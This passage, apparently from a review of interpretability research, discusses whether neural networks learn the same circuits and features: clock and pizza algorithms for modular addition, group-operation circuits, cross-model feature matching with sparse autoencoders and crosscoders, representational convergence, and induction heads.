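Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and showed that networks can also learn the task another way. The clock has to multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because the weight a head gives to a token depends on the input. In one design, with *p* = 59, they held the attention constant, so the network could only add the two positions before its layer of units. It still learned the task, using a method they called the pizza.

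The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions on the circle. A line from the centre through the midpoint runs at half the total angle, so it identifies the sum. The layer of units then doubles the angle with the help of absolute values, which a pair of units can compute. The score becomes

score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the same as in the clock. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, and for some pairs the sum cannbe recovered from the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. For 5 and 4 with p = 7, the right answer scores 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 at the three frequencies, compared with 1 at each frequency under the clock.

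Different frequencies fail on different pairs, so several circles together can cover all the pairs. The constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three circles. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from single circles of the constant-attention network, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

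They also measured whether a score responds in the same way to small changes in a and in b. This "gradient symmetry" was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one, so a small change in design seemed to have produced a different algorithm from the same data. As they increased the strength of attention from the first design to the second, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

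### One family of circuits, many members

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) moved from one task to a large class of tasks. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each combination. Modular addition is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. Mathematicians can represent each element as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Each group has a limited number of basic representations. For modular addition, they are rotations, one for each frequency, apart from a couple of trivial cases.

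Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices for a and b and multiply them. For each possible answer c, the network then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal. That sum is largest when c is correct, because the three matrices then cancel out. For modular addition the sum is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the clock is a special case.

They trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. When the task changed but the design didn't, the features changed in the way the mathematics required, which shows that the design alone doesn't produce the pattern. Studies of motifs in trained networks have mostly lacked this useful check.

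But the networks used different members of the family. Over 50 seeds on S5, the most common representations were the "sign", which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. Three others appeared less often, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. Networks also varied in how many representations they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for weak but not strong universality, since the networks shared an algorithm but not a fixed set of features. They still thought a "periodic table" of features might exist for real tasks.

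In modular addition with a prime p, variation between seeds in the learned frequencies is almost inevitable. Multiplying every number by 3 (mod p) keeps the addition table correct but turns frequency 3 into frequency 1. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies and about 3.8 million sets of five, so two seeds will rarely share a set. The variation among S5 networks is more informative because the representations of S5 differ in size and in which elements they can distinguish, so training could have favoured the same ones every time.

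Very small changes can change the outcome of a single run. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, a 2026 study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, changed only the order in which the computer added numbers, or the device it ran on. Individual seeds switched between generalising and failing to generalise, but the average rate of generalisation did not detectably change. A catalogue could therefore list how often a circuit appears under given conditions, but not whether a particular run will contain it.

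### Two accounts of the same units

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the S5 experiment and reaches a different conclusion about the algorithm. Its account uses subgroups, which are parts of a group where combining any two members gives another member. One example is the 24 reorderings of five objects that leave the first object in place. The cosets of a subgroup are its shifted copies. This subgroup has five, one for each place where the first object can end up, and together they cover all 120 reorderings.

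In this account, a typical unit checks whether the combined reordering belongs to one coset. The unit's input from a depends only on which coset a is in, and its input from b depends only on which coset b is in. These two inputs cancel if and only if the combined reordering is in the coset being checked. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify any reordering.

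Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the reorderings of six objects. More than 99% of the units showed the coset pattern to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the units that did not show it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. An ordinary unit passes on only positive sums, so it misses cases where the inputs fail to cancel but the sum is negative. The coset account therefore predicts, as the matrix account does not, that replacing the cut-off at zero with an absolute value should help. This change reduced the average error from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well, and Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional sign representation.

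Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had correctly described individual units but had not explained how the units work together. They found that each circuit contains a set of vectors that the representation only rearranges, and roughly one unit for each ordered pair of those vectors. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set has five vectors, so the circuit needs 25 units. Another representation, also four-dimensional, needs ten vectors and 100 units. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found the first more often than the second, although they had expected the dimension to matter. So it may be partly possible to predict how likely each member of a family is to appear.

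Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by turning it into a proof of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates by how much the right answer outscores the others. It then finds the largest possible difference between the real network's scores and the ideal ones. If the right answer's lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right on that input. A vague or incomplete explanation gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy close to zero.

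For 45 of 100 networks trained on S5, a proof based on the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, it gave no guarantee. Inspection showed that many of those networks did depart from the account, for example by lacking units for some pairs of vectors. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, although Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the way they turned it into a proof may have made the bound too low.

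All 100 of these networks had both the matrix property and the coset property. Using either property to identify the circuit would therefore have produced a match in every network, although the fuller explanation held for only about half. Interventions would not necessarily have exposed the false matches. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset study's interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as in the original study.

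### One abstract algorithm

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if n is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders after division by each of them identify any whole number from 0 to n − 1. For n = 91 = 7 × 13, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. A network could find a + b by computing each remainder separately and then finding the one answer that fits them all.

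A prime number has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues replaced exact remainder classes with "approximate cosets", which are runs of evenly spaced numbers such as c − d, c, c + d. The spacing d depends on the frequency. In the example with p = 7, the answers with positive scores form one approximate coset at k = 1 (1, 2 and 3) and another at k = 2 (2, 5 and 6), and only 2 belongs to both.

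They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 113 and eight for n = 1,130. The number should grow with the logarithm of n, and in trained networks it did, over several orders of magnitude. One-layer networks without trainable embeddings are an exception and learn all ⌊n/2⌋ frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes how many frequencies a network learns.

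The logarithmic growth is a real result, but it does not favour the new account over the older ones. The calculation starts from a sum of cosines of a + b − c, the formula Nanda and colleagues had already found, so anyone who accepted the clock account could have made the same prediction.

The definition of an approximate coset is also very broad, because it allows a run of any length short of the whole set of numbers. Any unit whose response follows a single wave will be active on such a run, so once researchers know that the units follow waves, they learn nothing more by finding approximate cosets. Ahnert and Fink's measure of gene circuits was too broad in a similar way.

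McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever n had suitable factors. Their early results showed a preference for frequencies that divide n, and so did their tests with n = 66. But many networks learned only one such frequency, along with others that match no exact remainder class, so the team relaxed the hypothesis to cover both kinds of frequency. They describe this openly, and it is a reasonable way to improve a theory, but the preference for exact classes can't then count as a new prediction of the relaxed version.

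McCracken and colleagues' evidence is strongest for the waves themselves. In the first layer, the input to almost every unit was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. This claim could have failed, since it contradicts the earlier description by Nanda and colleagues. When units were replaced with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

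### The shape of a representation

In December 2025, an overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, returned to the clock and pizza algorithms in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They studied all the units of one frequency together. With p = 59 there are 3,481 input pairs, and each pair gives one point in a space with one dimension per unit. The shape of this cloud of points shows what the layer has computed.

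Suppose each unit's input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ). If φ = ψ in every unit, the points representing the pairs (a, b) lie on a flat disc, which is the pizza. If φ and ψ vary independently, the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock would instead put all pairs with the same sum at the same point on a circle.

The team trained hundreds of one-layer networks of four designs. One added the two embeddings, one placed them side by side, one had constant attention, and one had ordinary trainable attention. They also examined 100 seeds of each design with one, two and three layers. The side-by-side design produced a torus in its first layer, and the other three mostly produced discs. Even a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published contained a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. The team concluded that the clock does not arise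 naturally.

Part of this result follows from the designs. A network that adds the embeddings sends both numbers through the same weights, so φ has to equal ψ. Constant attention and the side-by-side design can't multiply a by b before the first layer of units. Only trainable attention can, so it was the only design in which the clock could have appeared at that stage. It mostly did not, which is good evidence that the difference between clock and pizza had been overstated.

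How similar the constant and trainable attention designs are depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated distances between distributions, with zero meaning identical. For the inputs that most activate each unit, the distance between the two attention designs was only 0.03, compared with 0.29 between the adding and side-by-side designs. For gradient symmetry, however, the distance between the two attention designs was 0.78, which the researchers label a very strong difference. Some units in the trainable-attention networks also respond to products.

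The team argues that the torus and disc belong to one class, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and suggests that universality may mean learning a shared shape or a projection of it. This definition is also loose, because ignoring b is a linear projection of the torus too, and it leaves a circle on which only a matters. But the class excludes the clock's circle, which requires multiplication, so finding a trained network with a clock in its first layer could refute the team's claim. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, by contrast, was supposed to cover both clock and pizza.

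### What would count as a counterexample

Separately trained networks do not all learn the same instance of a circuit for these tasks. An accurate network that computed its answers without waves would also disprove the claim that they all learn circuits from the same family, and some networks may do this. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers, and in between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or on a more complicated curve.

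These figures probably overstate the number of exceptions. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if it scored at least 99.5% on their measure, which uses the four main directions in the embeddings. Two circles of similar size can mix in those directions and lower the score, even though the network uses both. The wave fits by McCracken and colleagues also suggest that waves are common in deeper networks. The obvious next step would be to replace the units in the non-circular networks with fitted waves and see whether the networks still add correctly.

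Among the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain, those with one of the two known defects had larger weights and higher error. This suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution, which may be why they don't fit the account. But if researchers call a network well-trained only when it fits the account, no network can count against it, so they would need to decide beforehand what error and weight size count as well-trained.

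A negative control would also help, like the networks with known algorithms that Sun and Toneva built. For modular addition, a network that has memorised its training pairs but not yet grokked is a ready-made control, because it uses a different method. If an abstract description fits that network as well as it fits one that has grokked, the description is too broad.

Work on grokking shows that more specific predictions are possible. Barez and colleagues describe an account by Varma and colleagues (2023) in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and a penalty on large weights leads the network to rely on the more efficient circuit. The account predicted, and experiments confirmed, that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on too little data. The abstract accounts of modular addition have not yet produced a confirmed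 prediction this specific, so the convergence they describe seems to be partly a discovery about first-layer units and partly a change in what counts as the same algorithm.

### What one task leaves out

Researchers chose these tasks because they already understood the mathematics. They knew to look for frequencies, representations and cosets, and could check every input. Stander and colleagues list these advantages but still found the work difficult. Three teams also explained the same small S5 networks in different ways. For most of what a language model does, researchers have no equivalent theory from which to guess what the circuit should look like, and they can't try every input.

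Each network was also trained on only one task, whereas many tasks share the same weights in a large model. Training hundreds of networks on modular addition can't show whether this sharing reduces the number of workable circuits, as extra demands do in models of gene networks, or whether a larger model has room for several circuits that do the same thing.

A language model may also solve modular addition in a way that would make no sense for a network trained on that task alone, so someone who had studied the task only in small networks could look for the wrong circuit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. When asked which month comes six months after August, or which day comes five days after Wednesday, the model reuses the base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary addition instead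 of having separate circuits for cycles of 12 and 7.

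## Matching neurons and features between models

Even without a theory of what a circuit should look like, researchers can check whether two models contain the same parts. They run both models on the same inputs, record how active each unit is, and pair the units whose activity rises and falls together. This method ignores the connections between units, so a match is better evidence of a shared feature than of a shared circuit.

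### Pairing units by their activity

Suppose u and v are the activations of one unit in model A and one unit in model B on the same images or tokens. The usual measure of their similarity is the Pearson correlation

ρ = E[(u − μᵤ)(v − μᵥ)] / (σᵤσᵥ)

where E is the average over all inputs, μ is a unit's mean activation and σ is its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one is always ten times as active. For each unit in A, the researcher keeps the unit in B with the highest correlation.

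Two units can correlate strongly and still represent different things, like the fur and dog detectors that Olah and colleagues described. About a tenth of ImageNet's thousand categories are dogs. Suppose the dog detector is active on 10% of the pictures, and the fur detector is active on those and another 2%. If each is either on or off, their correlation is 0.90. On pictures of cats and bears, the fur detector would be active most of the time and the dog detector hardly ever. Whether two units match therefore depends on the inputs researchers chose.

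In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with nearly the same design as AlexNet from different random starting weights, and all four were about equally accurate. In the first layer, the best correlations between two of the networks ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one. When the team allowed each unit only one partner, many of the weaker matches became much worse. They suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one of the six is left without a partner.

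Li and colleagues concluded that groups of units in different networks span the same low-dimensional spaces, but that the individual directions within those spaces differ. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) developed a theory for matching such groups and found less similarity than most researchers expected.

### Neurons that recur in language models

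The closest equivalent for language models is a study by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random seed. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the others. (Neurons here are the individual units in a transformer's feed-forward layers.)

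The medium-sized version has 98,304 neurons, so each neuron has many chances to find a partner. A simple null model would shuffle the tokens. With so much text, however, the best of 98,304 unrelated candidates would have a correlation below 0.001, and almost any real neuron would beat that, because all the copies process the same language. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They mixed the neurons in each layer at random, which roughly amounts to rotating the layer's axes, and looked for the best match among the mixtures:

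excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best ρ with a neuron − best ρ with a mixture)

They counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledged that they had no principled basis for this threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons passed, or a little over 1%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 small. These shares show that separate training runs rarely give a feature its own neuron, even when the models have the same design and training data. The shares don't measure how much information the copies have in common, since a neuron whose best matches averaged 0.9 would fail if the mixtures reached 0.45.

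Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Some respond to single letters, and 18 of the 26 English letters had at least one universal neuron. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine or places in Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons with similar effects, using the weights instead of the activations. From about the middle of GPT-2 medium onwards, more and more neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. In the last layers, neurons that lower such probabilities are more common. This pattern appeared in all five copies and largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

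A rarer type, the entropy neuron, changes how confident the model is. Just before the model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its running vector to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds a large amount in a direction that barely affects any token's score. Rescaling then shrinks everything else, which brings the scores closer together. With only two candidates whose scores differ by 2, the more likely one has a probability of 88%. Halving the difference reduces this to 73%. The team found such neurons in both sizes of GPT-2 and tested this explanation by fixing one neuron's activation at different values. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than correlation alone, because it includes the neuron's effect on the output.

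*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appeared early and became more common, and in the most stable layers over 90% of them remained universal between checkpoints. Removing them changed the model's predictions, while removing all the other neurons had little effect. If universal neurons are as rare as Gurnee and colleagues found, the model could predict almost as well without the vast majority of its neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication.

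### Comparing features across architectures

If features rarely have their own neuron, sparse autoencoders should be a better basis for comparison. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. The two models had the same tokenizer and training data. Mamba has no attention heads and instead passes information along the text in a state that it updates at each token.

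The team trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of the Pythia and Mamba models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature over a million tokens. They repeated the search in a second Pythia model with a different seed, and in a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model.

| What differs between the two sets of features | Average best correlation |
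|---|---|
| only the autoencoders' training | 0.81 |
| also the model's seed | 0.76 |
| also the architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the seed. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95 in Mamba. Matches tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 was most likely to match one around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. A direct comparison of the two models' neurons found almost no similarity.

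These averages may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia, because Mamba's 24 layers gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates as the second Pythia model did. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly. Correlation may therefore understate how many complex features the models share. The simple features it detects best are the kind that autoencoders also find in random transformers.

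*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported similar feature spaces across language models. Feature spaces can be similar even if most individual features don't match. According to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), pairing the features of separately trained autoencoders usually matches only a minority of them.

### Two autoencoders, one model

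The first row of the table matters most for a catalogue. It compares two sets of features from the same model, and their average correlation was still only 0.81, so the autoencoders themselves account for much of the mismatch.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired features one to one across autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it back had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) On a layer of Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%.

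Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia autoencoder still appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many of the unmatched features had clear explanations, so a feature that is easy to interpret won't necessarily reappear in another autoencoder.

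These percentages can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.81, because Wang and colleagues compared when features are active, while Paulo and Belrose compared their directions. Wang and colleagues also used an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

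The unstable features were not simply noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Suppose one autoencoder has three features along perpendicular axes, and another has features in the directions

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular, and they span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two autoencoders have no features in common. Li and colleagues had seen something similar in image classifiers eleven years earlier.

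A comparison between models therefore also requires comparing two autoencoders trained on the same model, to show the best match one could expect. If those two share 42% of their features, a 40% overlap between different models is close to the maximum, though it would look poor on its own. A model with random weights can supply the lower limit. A catalogue could also leave out features that appear in only one run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most repeatable ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

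### One dictionary for several models

Another way to avoid pairing separate dictionaries is to train one for all the models. A crosscoder does this by giving each feature a direction in every model. In a crosscoder for models A and B, the usual measure of how far feature i belongs to A is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where ‖dᵢᴬ‖ is the length of the feature's direction in A. A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 means that only A does.

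R alone can't establish what two models share, because both readings can be wrong. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training favours shared features, since it rewards features that help reconstruct both models at once. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features this measure assigns to one model correspond to concepts found in both.

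*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a stricter form of sharing. During training, the system encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and must reconstruct every model's activations from that single code, so the code has to contain information that carries over between models.

Ognev and colleagues combined the two ideas for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of features. About half the time during training, the system rescales the four models' codes, adds them up and keeps the most active features. The rest of the time, it chooses the features using one model alone, so that the dictionary also works without the others. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with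 83.1% for separate autoencoders.

The team could then freeze the dictionary and attach a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it. This worked for a model from another company and for one that mostly uses a different kind of attention. It is the closest anyone has come so far to looking up a new model's features in an existing catalogue.

However, much of the agreement comes from the training, which rewards the four models for using the same features. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly optimises two of their three criteria for sharing. The third criterion, whether a feature means the same thing in each model, is therefore more informative. Descriptions written for one model often worked for the others, but under the team's main labelling method, only about 11% of descriptions were clear enough to pass their threshold, similar to the rate for separate autoencoders.

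The features' effects matched less well between models than their meanings did. Scores for how well a description predicts when a feature is active correlated at about 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for scores of what the feature does to the output. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models partly differ in how they use the features they share.

### Do better models become more alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader form of convergence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. One of their arguments is that the more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them.

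Payne and Wagner's gene circuits behaved this way, since fewer wirings could meet two demands than one. But the argument applies more clearly to the information in a representation than to its shape. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider a model that computes its outputs as Wh(x), where h(x) is the representation of input x and W is a matrix of weights. For any invertible matrix V,

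Wh(x) = (WV⁻¹)(Vh(x))

Stretching one axis of a representation tenfold and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves every output unchanged but changes the distances between inputs in the representation. Adding tasks that use the representation in the same way therefore can't determine which version a model learns. That depends on other factors, such as the starting weights or a penalty on large weights.

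Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. More capable language models agreed better with the vision models. Agreement also seemed to increase with capability on other measures that compare all the distances or similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA).

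Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on such measures by chance. For the overlap of k neighbours among n inputs, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 1% here, whatever the size of the model. For CKA, Shi and colleagues give it as

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

where P is roughly the number of dimensions that a model's representation actually uses. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models that each use 100 dimensions have an expected score of 0.10, and two that each use 500 have one of 0.49. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best pair.

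The remedy resembles the rewired networks in biology. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and found the best pair of layers again for each shuffle. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and replaced the real score s with

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or with zero if s was below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.375, so calibration can reverse the order of two models.

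Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly place the same inputs close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

Two later studies dispute where to draw that line. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the smallest total distance. After calibration, the trees also matched more closely among better models, and the researchers took this as evidence of global convergence. When they required the distances to match as well, agreement weakened and the trend with model size flattened. In their view, the main distinction is between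 which inputs are related and how far apart those inputs are.

The result about trees mostly repeats the finding about neighbours, so it is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the connections that two models' trees shared.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend really disappeared. The pair of layers that scores highest by chance tends to set the calibration threshold, even if the real match lies in other layers, so calibration can subtract too much from larger models. In one family of Llama models, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When the team chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend.

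Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapsed on much larger collections of pictures unless they increased the number of neighbours in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale, since finding the same ten neighbours among a million inputs is a far finer test than finding them among a thousand. After recalibration, a fairly robust increase in agreement about rough neighbourhoods remains, but global convergence is still an open question.

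### From matched parts to matched circuits

None of these measures can establish that two models compute something in the same way. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition both place numbers on circles, so their number representations could match even though they then combine the numbers differently. Neighbour overlap is even less informative about circuits, because it describes the arrangement of a whole layer and doesn't identify any parts.

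Similar representations don't guarantee similar success either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike on reasoning problems they all failed (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems they all solved (0.830). A nearest-neighbour measure of similarity gave the same ordering, which also held in three of the four areas of reasoning tested. This may be because hard problems resemble one another in ways the models detect, but the result still weakens the case for treating similarity as a sign of shared reasoning. The study also found that models can represent information relevant to a task without using it.

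A failed match, too, is only weak evidence that the second model lacks the feature. The model may spread the feature over several units, or its autoencoder may have divided the same space differently. Before concluding that a circuit is missing, a researcher would have to search for the whole subspace and repeat the search with other autoencoders.

Matching still helps researchers decide where to look. If a known circuit runs from feature X to feature Y, and a new model has good matches for both, researchers can predict that changing X in the new model will change Y, and then test it. Olah and colleagues set a higher standard, which also requires the weights between the features to match. Wang and colleagues moved toward this standard by tracing one circuit in Mamba after matching its features.

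## Finding the same circuit in different language models

Wang and colleagues traced Mamba's induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a sequence it has seen before. This circuit is the strongest candidate for a catalogue entry because researchers know how it works step by step, have a simple test for it, and have reported it in dozens of models.

### How the circuit continues a sequence

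Suppose a transformer has read "plum seven kite moss plum" and must predict the next word. It can predict "seven" because that word followed "plum" earlier, even though the rules of English don't determine what comes next. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to make this prediction.

1. A previous-token head copies information from each word to the word after it. The vector at "seven" now records that the word is "seven" and that "plum" came just before.
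2. At the second "plum", a head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current word with these records. The record at "seven" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "seven" to the current position, which raises the score of "seven" as the next word.

The comparison in step 2 uses a query vector q for the current word and a key vector k for each word so far. The share of attention that goes to word j is

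exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kₘ)

where the sum runs over all five words. If q · k is 5 higher at "seven" than at the other four, "seven" receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention. The key at "seven" can reflect "plum" only if an earlier layer has already put that information there, so an ordinary transformer with one layer cannot form the circuit.

Wiring alone can't identify an induction head, because heads feed into other heads throughout a transformer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines one by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where knowledge of English can't help. The head has to attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and its output has to raise that token's score.

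*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) scores heads on the first condition from 0 to 1. The score is the average attention that a head gives to the right token during the second copy of a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, so a score near 1 is very unlikely to be an accident.

The cut-off matters too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head, so a search can find none. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads in each model. That works for choosing which heads to remove in an experiment, but it can't show that a model has induction heads, because even an untrained model has a top 2%.

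### Direct evidence in small models, correlation in large ones

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether these heads explain in-context learning, the improvement in a language model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's error on the 50th token and on the 500th, and tracked it as 34 transformers trained.

In every model with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. With a gap of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, while one-layer models developed neither the gap nor induction heads.

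The models also began to make the expected mistakes. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which the text repeats, but worse at completing "Mrs Potter" the first time it appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This timing is suggestive, but Olsson and colleagues pointed out another possible explanation. Models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that actually produce in-context learning. They also had only about 15 snapshots of training for the large models.

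They tested the link by changing the design. In the altered models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

kⱼ → σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number the model learns, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it.

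The strongest evidence came from ablations. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, the ablations clearly showed that the heads contributed, but gave weaker evidence that they accounted for most of it. The team ran no ablations on its full-scale models and described the evidence there as correlational, but argued that a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation for such smooth trends across model sizes.

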